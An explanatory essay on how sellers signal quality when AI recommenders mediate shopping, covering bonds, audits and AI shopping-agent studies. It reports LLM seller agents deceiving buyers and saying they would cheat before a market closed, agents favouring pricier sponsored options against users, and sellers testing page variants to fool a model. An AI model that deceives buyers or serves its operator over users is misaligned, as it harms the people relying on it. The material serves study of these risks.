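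In Spence's example, a less able worker is worth 1 to an employer and a more able worker is worth 2. Each unit of education costs the less able worker 1 and the more able worker 0.5. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. Only the more able worker gets the education, because it raises pay by 1 and costs that worker 0.75, whereas it would cost the less able worker 1.5. Employers can then tell the two apart even if the education taught the workers nothing.

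A seller's signal is informative if it costs good sellers less than they gain from being believed, but would cost bad sellers more than they would gain. Fake verified reviews fail this test because a maker of cheaper earbuds pays less for each fake and earns the money back sooner.

Good and bad sellers can also face the same price, as long as bad sellers gain less by paying it.

### Advertising that only good sellers can afford

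In 1974 the economist Phillip Nelson argued that an advertisement can inform buyers even if it contains no facts, because a firm that advertises heavily must expect repeat customers. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts formalized this in 1986 with a model in which a firm can signal quality through both its advertising and its price.

Suppose a coffee roaster makes $8 on each bag. Customers buy five bags if they like the coffee and one if they don't, so a new customer is worth $40 to a good roaster and $8 to a bad one. If winning each customer costs $15 in advertising, only the good roaster can advertise at a profit.

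This signal works less well for products people buy once every few years, such as earbuds or office chairs. Buyers also need to see that the advertising was expensive, as they can with a commercial during a cup final. An AI recommender mostly reads text, which doesn't show what the seller paid for it. The signal also doesn't reduce the waste in the contest model, because the money is gone once the seller has spent it.

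### Future profits as a guarantee

Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler explained in 1981 how fear of losing later sales can keep a firm honest with its customers, much as fear of retaliation can keep rivals from breaking a truce. This works only if prices stay above cost, because otherwise the firm loses no profit when customers leave.

Suppose a seller makes $4 on an honest sale and $6 on a dishonest one, and a cheated buyer never returns. An honest seller earns at least as much per customer if its customers buy at least 1.5 times on average.

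The guarantee fails when a seller plans to close or change its name, and it gives buyers no reason to trust a new seller with no sales.

### Sellers who pay for honest reviews

Newcomers on Taobao, a large Chinese marketplace, had another way to show their quality. A seller could promise a rebate to every customer who wrote a detailed review, positive or negative, and couldn't choose which customers to reward. The average rebate was about 20 cents, and Taobao listed the promises publicly, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal.

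*Buying Reputation as a Signal of Quality* (Li, Tadelis and Zhou, 2020) examines which sellers made these promises. Their 2016 working paper reported that items with rebates had nearly 30% higher sales and came from better sellers.

Good sellers have more reason to pay for honest reviews because those reviews help them. Suppose a good review adds $1 to a seller's future profits, a bad one takes $1 away, and the seller pays a 20-cent rebate for each review. If 80% of buyers are happy, each review is worth 60 cents on average, and the seller gains 40 cents after the rebate. If only 30% are happy, each review loses the seller 40 cents on average, and the rebate raises the loss to 60 cents.

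The offer doesn't always separate good sellers from bad ones. Li (2010) modelled a similar scheme and found an outcome in which both types offer the rebate. Buyers then learn nothing from the offer, but they can still tell from the extra reviews which sellers are good.

A bigger problem is that rebates can make buyers grateful, and so more lenient. Cabral and Li (2012) offered rebates for feedback on eBay and found that, when shipping was slow, buyers who had been offered one were less likely to leave negative feedback. A seller can therefore improve its reviews by offering a rebate, even if the rebate is nominally for honest feedback. Chatbots weaken the scheme further, since a buyer can now use one to write a detailed review of unopened earbuds and collect 20 cents.

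### Signals that AI makes cheap

Reviews are one of many signals that used to work because good writing took effort. Suppose an honest earbud maker with its own test results can publish a detailed buying guide for $500, while a maker with no results would have to pay writers $3,000 to invent convincing ones. If looking knowledgeable is worth $2,000, only the honest maker publishes. Once a chatbot can write either guide for $20, both makers publish, and requiring more guides doesn't distinguish them because each extra guide costs both the same.

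*AI and the Market for Signals* (Cetemen and Ozdenoren, 2026) models workers who show their ability through what they produce. The workers can buy AI output that employers can't distinguish from their own. Employers can still identify the abler workers at first, but only because the ablest work harder than they did before AI to stay ahead of weaker workers who buy output. In education, where the output has no value except as a signal, effort falls to zero as AI becomes nearly free, and every worker ends up with what the least able worker gets.

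Cetemen and Ozdenoren cite research on a job platform that introduced an AI writing tool. The link between cover letter quality and the chance of a callback weakened by half, and employers gave more weight to work histories. They also cite a test at a British university in which examiners missed 94% of exam answers written by AI.

Paying only for provably human output would restore the signal in the model, but a determined writer can often remove the watermarks that AI companies put in text. An AI recommender could, like the employers, rely more on records that are harder to fake, such as a seller's history of deliveries and returns.

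### Bonds that only liars lose

A bond is money that a seller stakes on a claim and loses if the claim turns out to be false. AI doesn't make bonds cheaper for liars, because the cost comes from losing the money. An honest seller gets its money back, so its only cost is having the money tied up. Unlike a reputation, a bond can also deter a seller that is making its last sale.

Marshall Van Alstyne of Boston University and his colleagues call their version of a forfeitable bond a truth warrant. A seller who chooses to offer one deposits money with a third party to back a claim. A buyer who thinks the claim is false can pay a small fee to challenge it and receives the deposit if the challenge succeeds.

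*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested truth warrants in TruthMarketTwin, a simulated market where AI agents are the buyers and sellers. A high-quality product costs $4 to make, sells for $8 and is worth $12 to the buyer. A low-quality one costs $2, sells for $3 and is worth $4. Sellers can't change these prices, but they can describe a low-quality product as high-quality and charge $8 for it. The bond on a high-quality claim is $8, and a challenge costs $1.

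| What the seller does | Seller's profit | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Sells high quality honestly | $4 | $4 |
| Sells low quality honestly | $1 | $1 |
| Sells low quality as high, and keeps the bond or never posted one | $6 | –$4 |
| Sells low quality as high, and loses the bond | –$2 | $3 |

A seller caught lying loses $2, because forfeiting the $8 bond cancels out the whole sale price and the product still cost $2 to make. The bond has the same effect on the seller as a money-back guarantee that lets the buyer keep the product, except that a third party already holds the money and decides who gets it.

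### How often buyers have to challenge

If buyers successfully challenge a share p of the lies, a lie backed by a bond earns 6 − 8p dollars on average. When p is above 1/4, that is less than the $4 from an honest high-quality sale.

That threshold applies only to a seller that can make the better product. For a seller that can only make the low-quality one, honesty earns $1, and lying earns less only when p is above 5/8. For a seller whose product nobody would buy if it were described accurately, such as the contact database in the Toolflation experiment, the threshold rises to 3/4. Unless the bonds are larger, they are therefore weakest against the sellers that buyers most need protection from.

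The bond has to exceed the extra profit from lying divided by the chance of losing the bond.

| Chance of losing the bond | Bond needed if the seller could make high quality | Bond needed if it can make only low quality |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $4 | $10 |
| 25% | $8 | $20 |
| 10% | $20 | $50 |

The seller's budget also affects how many lies buyers must catch. Each seller in TruthMarketTwin had $18 a round to spend on production, enough for four high-quality products or nine low-quality ones. Four honest sales earn $16, while nine dishonest ones earn 54 − 72p dollars, where p is the share of lies buyers catch. Buyers therefore have to catch about 53% of lies to make honesty as profitable as lying, more than double the share needed if you compare only the profit on a single item.

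A lying seller loses its bond only if the buyer notices the lie, challenges it and wins. If half of cheated buyers notice, 60% of those challenge and the judge gets 90% of cases right, lying sellers lose their bonds 27% of the time. That is just above the lowest threshold and far below the others.

### What the AI sellers did

Lei and colleagues ran the market five times with ratings alone and five times with ratings and bonds. Each run had ten sellers, ten buyers and ten rounds. The table gives averages per run.

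| | Ratings only | Ratings and bonds |
|---|---|---|
| Products sold | 357.0 | 461.6 |
| Low quality sold as high | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| Total seller profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Total buyer gain | $776 | $1,485 |

With bonds, sellers lied less and made more high-quality products, and both buyers and sellers did better. Deceptive sales fell from 13% to 3% of the total. Sellers also kept making high-quality products in the last rounds, when they had little left to gain from good ratings. In interviews during the ratings-only runs, every seller said it would switch to low quality if the market were about to close.

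The totals are weaker evidence for bonds than they seem, however. The 14 remaining lies brought in $84, or the full $6 each, so no seller lost a bond. Either the liars didn't post bonds or the buyers didn't challenge them. The threat of losing a bond may have deterred lying, but sellers in the bond market also read instructions explaining the rewards of honest advertising, which may have influenced them.

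Sellers also had no need to offer bonds, because the buyers had enough money to buy everything on sale. Lei and colleagues point out that a seller that cared only about profit would have lied without a bond every time. Ten such sellers would have made $5,400 per run, more than three times what the sellers made in either market. The agents all ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, which seems to have been too honest or too unskilled to exploit the market. A newer model might be more honest or more skilled.

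Lei and colleagues also posted alarming messages on the sellers' message channel, to see whether financial pressure would make them lie.

| Message to sellers | Lies per run, ratings only | Lies per run, ratings and bonds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| Platform fees have risen | 7.4 | 0.0 |
| Rivals are cutting prices | 9.8 | 8.0 |
| A loan payment is due | 9.6 | 1.0 |

Bonds did almost nothing in the price war. Lei and colleagues suggest that thinner profit margins made honesty less attractive, but prices in the simulation were fixed, so the price-war message didn't change anyone's margin. The variation in the number of lies between runs was also nearly as large as the averages. More surprisingly, in the ratings-only market, sellers lied far less after the messages than in runs without them, and this drop was bigger than the one from bonds. The sellers could talk to each other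 in the runs with messages, which may explain the difference. GPT-4o's behaviour depended on much more than the payoffs.

The theoretical case for bonds is stronger when buyers are careful. If buyers reject any claim of high quality that isn't backed by a bond, a liar can't sell without one and an honest seller has good reason to post one. An AI recommender could apply that rule across a whole market, which individual shoppers can't do.

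### Experiments with people

*Truth warrants* have also been tested with human buyers. *Truth Warrants Increase Economic Value and Accelerate Product Sales in Digital Marketplaces* (2025) describes a game in which 250 Americans bought products from seven software sellers over seven rounds. Half the buyers saw only ratings, and the other half also saw which products had a bond. The sellers followed fixed strategies, such as building a good record and then cheating. The paper's estimates imply the following for products with a neutral rating.

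| | Units sold per round | Round of first sale |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings-only market | 0.37 | 5.1 |
| Bond market, product without a bond | 0.19 | 6.6 |
| Bond market, product with a bond | 0.49 | 3.2 |

Bonds helped products sell sooner, which is valuable for a newcomer with no ratings. But much of this advantage came from taking sales away from products without bonds, which sold half as well as they would have in the ratings-only market. An honest seller that can't afford a bond could therefore lose sales when its rivals start offering them.

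Buyers were worse off overall. Products with bonds cost $12 instead of $10, buyers had no extra money to spend, and total sales fell by 11.4%. The penalty was also too small by the paper's own standard, which requires a caught liar to lose money. A liar that forfeited the $8 bond still made $2 on the $12 sale, compared with $6 for an honest seller. The paper reports that false claims fell, but notes that this result still needs a statistical test.

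In *Truth warrants*, Nichols (2025) tested the idea on 5,277 people who shared or rated news headlines. In the first experiment, participants earned 5 cents for sharing an interesting headline and lost 5 cents for sharing a boring one, whether or not it was true. Some could also vouch for a headline, which earned them 10 cents if it was true and cost them 10 cents if it was false. Others could vouch for free.

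People who risked 10 cents when vouching shared 24 percentage points more of the true headlines and 8 points fewer of the false ones than people who had no way to vouch. Free vouching raised the sharing of true headlines by 10 points but did not reduce the sharing of false ones. The risk of losing money therefore mattered, though Nichols also paid people for vouching correctly, which an ordinary bond wouldn't do.

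In the second experiment, readers rated the accuracy of headlines on a scale from 1 to 7. A label showing that someone had staked money on a headline raised the average rating of true headlines from about 5.1 to 5.4 and of false ones from about 2.1 to 2.4. The occasional liar who accepts the risk therefore gains credibility until someone challenges the claim. A recommender could limit this by waiting until the challenge period ends before giving a bond full weight.

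### Audits in place of deposits

Bonds rely on buyers to detect lies, but a platform could look for them itself. *Audited Auctions* (Parker, Maayan and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for online advertising, where the highest bidder usually wins the space even if its advertisement harms the people who see it. The platform would audit some advertisers after the auction and charge them a penalty that rises with the harm they caused.

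Suppose a seller of sham supplements expects to make $500 from an advertisement that would do $2,000 of harm. If the platform audits one advertiser in ten and charges ten times the harm, the seller faces a 10% chance of a $20,000 penalty, or $2,000 on average. That is more than the advertisement would earn, so the seller stays out of the auction. An honest advertiser owes nothing and bids as it did before. Parker and colleagues prove that, when the penalty applies to everyone who takes part, it affects who enters but not how much they bid.

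Audits of political advertisements on the social network X could be worth $1 million to $10 million a month to society, according to one estimate presented as illustrative and too rough for a forecast. The same rules could apply to paid placements in AI assistants.

With audits, honest sellers don't have to tie up money, but a small firm may not be able to pay a $20,000 penalty. The platform also has to measure the harm accurately, and the model assumes it can.

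### Who decides whether a claim is false

TruthMarketTwin and the market game both used a judge that always knew a product's true quality. In real disputes, someone has to decide who is right. R Street Institute's *Free-Market Solutions to Misinformation and Disinformation on Social Networks* suggests an independent panel of reviewers, while Nichols prefers random juries of users, citing evidence that they can judge news about as accurately as experts. But a jury can't tell whether earbuds last eight hours without testing them, and nobody will pay a laboratory $300 to settle an $8 dispute. If 1,000 buyers made the same complaint, one test could settle $8,000 of claims, so bonds suit claims that apply to every unit sold.

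A judge that makes mistakes also encourages false challenges. With a $1 fee and an $8 bond, a dishonest buyer gains by challenging every honest sale if the judge wrongly sides with buyers more than one time in eight. If every buyer did this and the judge erred one time in eight, the honest high-quality seller would lose, on average, $1 of its $4 profit on each sale. Raising the fee to $4 would make false challenges unprofitable unless the judge was wrong more than half the time, but buyers with genuine complaints would have to risk more.

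Some buyers in the market game challenged true claims in the hope of winning the deposit, and lost their fees because the judge made no mistakes. Rivals might also make false challenges to freeze a competitor's money while the judge decides. Accepting challenges only from verified buyers would force a rival to buy the product first. The fee could also go to the seller when a challenge fails. In the market game, the platform keeps the fee, so it earns more when there are more disputes.

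### Claims that nobody can check

R Street points out that bonds can't back opinions. Nobody can prove that a chair isn't the "best" or that earbuds don't sound "rich", so such claims remain cheap talk. The CORE rewrites also showed that sellers can win over most assistants without inventing numbers.

A recommender could give no weight to "best" unless the seller attaches a narrower claim, such as the highest score in a named test on a given date. But a narrow claim can be true and still mislead. A seller could safely stake money on "up to eight hours" of battery life if the earbuds lasted that long once, at low volume. It could also post a large bond on an irrelevant claim, such as the colour of the case, to look trustworthy. The recommender would have to count the bond only as evidence for the exact claim it covers, and check the terms in the records of whoever holds the money.

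### Sellers who can't spare the money

The bond also has to grow with the number of buyers who rely on the claim. A single $8 deposit on a web page won't deter a lie that brings in 1,000 sales. Nichols suggests making the deposit proportional to the size of the audience.

A bond large enough to deter gaming can require a lot of capital. A shoe firm that gains $40,000 by gaming while its rivals don't would need to post more than $80,000 if it had a 50% chance of getting caught. Keeping $80,000 on deposit would cost a large company that borrows at 8% $6,400 a year, and a small one that borrows at 20% $16,000. If the small firm can't afford that, the bond separates the sellers by wealth, even when both are honest.

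A platform could avoid most of this by holding back payments until the challenge period ends. In TruthMarketTwin the bond equals the sale price, so the buyer's $8 payment could serve as the bond. The seller would still have to pay for production while it waits, but its bond would grow automatically with its sales. This works only when the platform handles the payment, which AI assistants rarely do.

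### Paying for facts that someone has checked

Buyers could also pay for evidence before choosing a product, which would leave fewer disputes to settle afterwards. *Paying to Know* (Ventirozos and Shardlow, 2026) proposes a market in which shopping agents buy verified facts for small sums, using payment systems such as x402.

In one example, an agent is looking for a reliable used car under £9,000. The free listing gives the model, mileage, photographs and price. The agent pays the seller £0.25 for a summary of the service history, then £1.50 for a fuller record with measurements of the tyres and brakes. It pays other companies small fees to check whether the car is stolen, has unpaid finance or was once written off. It puts down about £20 towards an independent inspection only if the car passes.

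For a £25 car part, the agent would spend only a few pence on checks. It might pay a fraction of a penny to confirm that the part fits, 3p for the supplier's record of returns and disputes, and 5p for a certificate of materials.

The evidence is useful because some of it comes from registries, insurers and inspectors, whose records the seller can't edit. The payments don't make the facts true, since a dishonest seller would also sell a forged service history. Ventirozos and Shardlow also want paid reviewers to stake their reputations, so that those whose claims prove false lose future work.

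Good sellers would gain more from this market than bad ones, because scrutiny helps them. A seller with a poor record can decline to sell the damaging facts, but if most honest sellers disclose the same kind of facts, an agent can treat the refusal as a warning. An assistant that serves millions of people could also buy the certificate for a car part once and use it for every customer, which would lower the cost to buyers but also reduce the income of whoever checked the facts.

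Ventirozos and Shardlow propose this but haven't tested it. They acknowledge that sellers and reviewers could collude, that people could use false identities to stake money on fake reviews, and that sellers could use an agent's questions to charge its owner more.

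## Whether the AI intermediary weighs signals well and wants to

A verified purchase or a bond protects buyers only if the AI recommender gives it the right weight. Researchers can test this by having AI models shop in mock stores. But a recommender that can weigh these signals well may not do so, because the company that runs it may earn more from recommending a worse product.

### What moves an AI shopper

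In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock online shop to find out what makes a shopping agent choose one product over another. Three of the five authors work at Columbia and Yale. The other two work at MyCustomAI, an AI company that hosts the test software and could benefit from retailers' interest in the subject.

The shop displayed eight Amazon listings at a time, in two rows of four. The researchers shuffled the listings and randomly changed their prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and tags. The tags included "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick", which is a marketplace's endorsement. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each made almost 4,000 choices on behalf of a typical shopper.

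| Chance that the model picks a product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best position, all eight products identical | 27% | 37% | 20% |
| Worst position, all eight products identical | 3% | 4% | 6% |
| 10% product, after adding a "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| 10% product, after raising its rating by 0.1 stars | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| 10% product, after adding an "Overall Pick" tag | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |

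The first two rows apply the paper's estimates to eight identical products, each of which should get 12.5%. GPT-4.1 favoured the top left corner and Claude Sonnet 4 the middle of the top row, so the best position depends on the model. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference, and position still mattered when they received a plain list of data instead of a web page.

The models' response to the "Overall Pick" tag is harder to call a mistake, because a real marketplace may base the tag on sales and returns, which can make it good evidence. In this test the tag meant nothing, but the models had no way to find that out. Their response also gives great power to whoever awards the tag. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, a product with the tag could cost 138% more without losing sales.

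When one product had a rating 0.1 stars higher than otherwise identical rivals, Claude Sonnet 4 bought a different one about 29% of the time and GPT-4.1 about 15%. A seller that makes its product slightly better therefore can't count on an agent choosing it.

These models date from 2025, but later work also found that agents and people respond to different things. Sabbah and Acar (2026), in the Harvard Business Review article *Traditional Marketing Doesn't Work on AI Shopping Agents*, tested eight common promotions on four models. Only product ratings consistently influenced the agents as they influence people. Low-stock warnings and crossed-out prices had mixed or negative effects. Businesses therefore lose some old tricks, but ratings are the signal that Amazon sellers were buying with refunds.

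### Fake deals and fake shops

In November 2026, the search-marketing site Search Engine Journal published a harsher test by its columnist Slobodan Manic. *AI Shoppers Bought An Obviously Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) reports that nine models went Christmas shopping 6,156 times and bought an obviously fake deal 37% of the time. The site's readers work in marketing and have a commercial interest in what sways AI agents.

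Only Claude Opus never bought the fake. If each model made the same number of trips, the other eight bought it about 42% of the time on average. A shopper's risk therefore depends heavily on which model does the shopping. These rates come from a trap that Manic set, so they don't show how often models would meet one in real shops.

Podqi, a company that protects brands from counterfeits and so benefits when brands worry about them, studied real shop addresses. In September 2026 it asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy products from 151 brands and collected 6,795 answers. Risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's, according to *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026). Of the answers with a risky site, 57% recommended it, 34% listed it without comment and 9% warned against it.

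Podqi defined risk broadly. It included abandoned web addresses, which a scammer might later take over, and counted answers that mentioned a risky site only to warn about it, according to Antipov (2026) in *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины*. By the figures above, about 5% of all answers recommended a risky site. The overall rate fell from 12% to 7% between the two rounds of testing in September.

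The assistants did worst on questions about a brand's regional shops, where 16% of answers contained a risky address. Some answers included regional sites for brands that had none. In one, Perplexity presented an unrelated site as the official shop of the clothing brand Stüssy and guaranteed that the goods were authentic. Risky links appeared about half as often for well-known brands as for small ones.

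Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* used a narrower definition, counting only links to sites that attackers controlled, and found them in 1.7% of 2,905 answers. Its questions also differed, since many were about logging in to an account. Perplexity again did worst.

### Why one error is worth more to exploit

A person who falls for a fake shop makes one bad purchase, but an AI assistant can repeat the mistake for everyone who asks the same question. Affonso (2026) argues in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* that human shoppers are hard to exploit on a large scale because they differ, while a shared AI model is a single, predictable target.

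A low average error rate offers less protection than it seems to, because sellers can search for the errors. Suppose 5% of the ways to write a product page would fool a model. A seller that tries 60 versions at 5 cents each spends $3 and has a 95% chance of finding at least one that works. If the winning page brings 1,000 extra sales of the cheaper earbuds, the seller earns $12,250. A shop can also test pages on people, but it needs many more visitors because people vary so much.

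Allouah and colleagues gave a language model one product's listing and its rivals' market shares, and asked it to rewrite the description without inventing features. In three-quarters of the cases, the rewrite made no significant difference. In the rest the gain was often large. One rewrite raised a phone cover's market share by 23.6 percentage points when Gemini was the buyer. A seller can publish only the versions that work.

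Assistants are less predictable than Affonso assumes. ChatGPT gives different product lists to people who ask the same question, so even a good trick works only some of the time. Tricks can also stop working when the model changes. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top. But the seller can rerun its 60 tests for another $3.

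A shared model also makes mistakes easier to fix. If an AI company blocks a fake shop once, it protects all of its users, whereas shoppers who find the shop on their own must each learn that it is fake.

### Records that a shopper would never check

The best argument for AI recommenders is that they can check far more than people do. Software could look up a company's registration, the age of its web address and its history of returns before every purchase, which few shoppers would do for a $25 cable.

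In *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets*, Lucier, Immorlica and colleagues (2026) proved in a model that making checks easier, while keeping them equally deep, makes buyers better off in the long run and helps the market learn which sellers are good. Most of the authors work at Microsoft, which sells AI agents.

More thorough checks by AI agents can make a platform's records less informative. Suppose an agent asks a caterer whether it is free on a certain date and whether it can cook for a guest with allergies. If the platform records only that the caterer "failed", later customers can't tell whether it was booked or couldn't cook for the guest, and they may wrongly rule it out. Before agents asked about allergies, customers discovered the problem at the event and reported it as the reason. The platform can avoid losing this information by recording the result of each check.

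The model assumes that every check reveals the truth. In practice, a dishonest caterer can lie when an agent asks about allergies, so the extra checks help most when the answers come from someone other than the seller.

Assistants don't always use available records. Russell & Bromley, a British shoe retailer, went into administration in January 2026 and became part of Next. Scammers then copied its website, and ChatGPT recommended the copies. Buyers lost money and exposed their payment details, according to Android Authority's *ChatGPT caught recommending scam products*. Public reports of the retailer's closure could have alerted the assistant.

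Each check costs the AI company a little money, while the buyer bears the loss from a bad purchase. So even a company that could prevent most errors may not pay for enough checks.

### When the operator's interest enters

In Allouah and colleagues' test, a "Sponsored" tag made all three models less likely to choose a product, but the models had been instructed to do their best for the shopper and given no reason to prefer a sponsor. A study at Princeton and the University of Washington tested agents booking flights where the platform's interest conflicted with the user's. Fifteen of the 23 models favoured a more expensive sponsored flight in over half of cases, according to Shopifreaks' *AI shopping agents tend to push pricier sponsored options* (2026). How a model weighs an advertisement may depend on whose interests its operator has set it up to serve.

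Affonso's model shows how an operator could come to profit from an AI agent's mistakes without planning to. The agent chooses for buyers in one marketplace with six sellers of different quality. It values quality and low prices, but also favours products near the top of the list and products with badges or persuasive descriptions.

The marketplace decides how much the ranking depends on quality and how much on sellers' bids. Sellers decide how much to bid and how hard to push their descriptions. Software plays both roles for 20,000 rounds, repeating whatever has earned the most. The buyer's gain is the quality of the chosen product minus its price.

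| Who adapts to the agent's biases | Buyers' average gain | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.303 | – |
| Sellers only | 0.333 | +9.6% |
| Marketplace only | 0.222 | –27.0% |
| Both | 0.191 | –37.1% |

Buyers benefit when only the sellers adapt. Better sellers have higher margins and can spend more on persuasion, which shifts sales toward good products. Dellarocas described this helpful kind of manipulation in online reviews. Once the marketplace sells the top positions, where persuasion works best, weak sellers can buy them. The worst seller's share of sales then rises from 5.5% to 18.6%.

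Affonso calls this "vertical tacit collusion". In ordinary tacit collusion, rivals keep prices high without an agreement, and each has to resist undercutting the others. Here the marketplace and the sellers profit from the same bias, so they don't need to hold back or even know each other's plans. This arrangement leaves no signs of coordination, which competition authorities usually look for.

Affonso then fixed the marketplace's rule and let only the sellers adapt. At bid weights from zero to 0.67, sellers' efforts raised buyers' gains by 7% to 9%. When bids alone decided the ranking (a weight of 1), sellers' efforts cut buyers' gains by 69%. Affonso describes the change as a switch, but tested no weights between 0.67 and 1, so it could be gradual within that range.

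The agent in this simulation is a formula, with biases based partly on the mock-shop results for the 2025 models. Position bias alone produced 79% of the total harm, and the collusion disappeared when Affonso removed the biases. The AI company could therefore prevent most of the harm by removing these biases from its model.

An AI intermediary's incentive to weigh signals well depends on what else its operator owns. A shopping agent that works across many shops gains from choosing well. A marketplace whose agent shops in its own store, as Amazon's Rufus does, has less reason to remove the agent's bias toward top positions, because that bias makes those positions valuable.

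### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI doesn't own a marketplace, but it sells advertising. It began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on February 9, 2026, for adults on the Free and Go plans but not on its more expensive plans. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) states that ads don't influence answers and are labeled as sponsored, and that advertisers can't see users' chats. The month before, chief executive Sam Altman promised that "we will not accept money to influence the answer ChatGPT gives you", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads on ChatGPT, Promises Answers Will Stay Independent*.

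OpenAI has also described how it keeps ads and answers apart. The advertising system turns the conversation into search queries, finds possible ads, and uses a language model to interpret the chat and nominate candidates. It runs separately from the system that writes the reply, so that a fault in one doesn't delay the other, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). An auction follows the nominations, according to Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026).

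Separate systems for ads and answers make it harder for a single advertiser to pay to get into an answer. They can't rule out subtler influence, because the same company trains the model and decides what counts as a helpful reply. If a later model named fewer products, for example, sellers would have more reason to buy ads, even though no advertiser had paid for the change.

ChatGPT's ad business has grown quickly. By October 21, its ads had reached 89 countries and over 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. At the end of August, ads were bringing in revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion. With 1.2 billion weekly users, that is less than a dollar a year per user, though many see no ads.

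OpenAI changed its advertising rules four times between March and August, according to Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*. At launch it kept ads away from sensitive topics such as health, but by August it allowed some health and finance ads. In September it began testing business-sponsored agents that users can talk to after clicking an ad, according to OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*. A user may then be taking advice inside ChatGPT from software that works for the seller. Google also places ads inside its AI Overviews and AI Mode.

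Selling ads gives an AI company one good reason to fight gaming, because a shoe firm that can trick its way into answers for free won't pay for an ad. But it also gives the company a reason not to make free answers so good that nobody needs to look at the ads.

### Whether users would leave

The usual reply is that users will abandon an assistant that misleads them. Suppose an honest assistant earns $1 a month from each user and loses 5% of its users every month. It then earns $20 per user over time. If biased answers raise its income to $1.20 a month per user but 6% of users now leave every month, it still earns $20. One extra departure per 100 users each month therefore cancels a 20% increase in income per user.

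Because users can leave, they are well protected against errors they can see. Someone who loses money to a fake shoe shop may stop trusting the assistant that recommended it. But users rarely notice a recommendation that is only slightly worse. If bias drives nobody away, the biased assistant earns $24 per user and the honest one earns $20.

In March 2026 OpenAI reported that its ads had not affected measures of consumer trust and that few users dismissed them. OpenAI's page doesn't define the measures, and they concern ads that users can see. Trust would also hold steady if answers became slightly biased and nobody noticed. Users who object to ads can pay for a plan without them or switch to an assistant that has none. Claude, for example, was ad-free when ChatGPT's ads began.

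### Whether the weights should be public

Publishing how a recommender weighs signals would help honest sellers see what to improve. A shop that learns that late deliveries count heavily can hire another driver. Publication would also make favouritism easier to spot, and make it harder for a platform to quietly abandon a promise to give ratings less weight than its data suggest.

Sellers may target the specific signals a recommender uses. Suppose it uses two of ten possible signals and each costs $1,000 to fake. A seller that knows which two can fake them for $2,000, while one that doesn't has to spend $10,000 faking all ten to be sure. If a rule is built to anticipate gaming, like the one in the Kenyan phone experiment, its performance drops less when it becomes public.

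Secrecy is also hard to keep. Allouah and colleagues worked out from the outside how much weight each model gave to a badge or an extra tenth of a star. A GEO vendor could do the same and spread the cost among its many clients, but a one-person soap maker couldn't. Secrecy may therefore hide the weights more from small honest sellers than from the sellers it is meant to stop.

A language model has no list of weights for ranking signals that its developer could publish. Its preferences emerge from training, so even the developer has to measure them. Allouah and colleagues propose public dashboards that report each agent's measured response to position, price, ratings and tags. Developers would have to repeat the tests with every release, since an update can reverse a preference.

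A platform could publish some rules and hide others, as schools publish a syllabus but not the exam questions. It could announce that it counts delivery records and independently checked claims, but keep secret which sellers it will inspect and which patterns it treats as suspicious. Even public rules about real performance can be gamed, since a seller can lower its return rate by making returns difficult instead of making better earbuds.

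### Who could audit

Outsiders can already test AI assistants by asking them questions and counting the mistakes. The British consumer organisation Which? put 40 questions to each of six AI tools and assessed the answers. It has less to gain from alarming results than Podqi, which sells a remedy. Outsiders can also study the ads that assistants show, since users can see them. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) uses a large-scale analysis to examine who gets them.

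It is much harder to test whether ads influence answers. Fastline Marketing Group's *Understanding the difference between a policy commitment and a technical guarantee* points out that users cannot verify OpenAI's promise that they don't, and that no third party reviews it. For advertisers, however, OpenAI was developing pilots in October 2026 with two outside firms, DoubleVerify and IAS, to assess whether ads appear beside suitable conversations, according to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026).

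An outside auditor could ask the same shopping questions on a plan with ads and a plan without, then compare how often the answers name advertisers. About 290 answers from each plan would usually be enough to detect a difference between true rates of 20% and 30%, but detecting a difference between 20% and 22% would take about 6,500 from each.

Even a large test could mislead. The two plans may run different models, which would produce a gap that has nothing to do with ads. If they run the same model, any bias from its training would appear on both plans, and the comparison would show no gap.

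OpenAI could run a better test by pausing a random selection of advertisers' campaigns for a month and having an auditor check whether ChatGPT named those brands less often. That would detect a direct link between payment and answers. To learn whether advertising income had shaped the model's training, the auditor would also need internal records of how the company chose its training goals. A regulator can demand those records, but an outside researcher can't.
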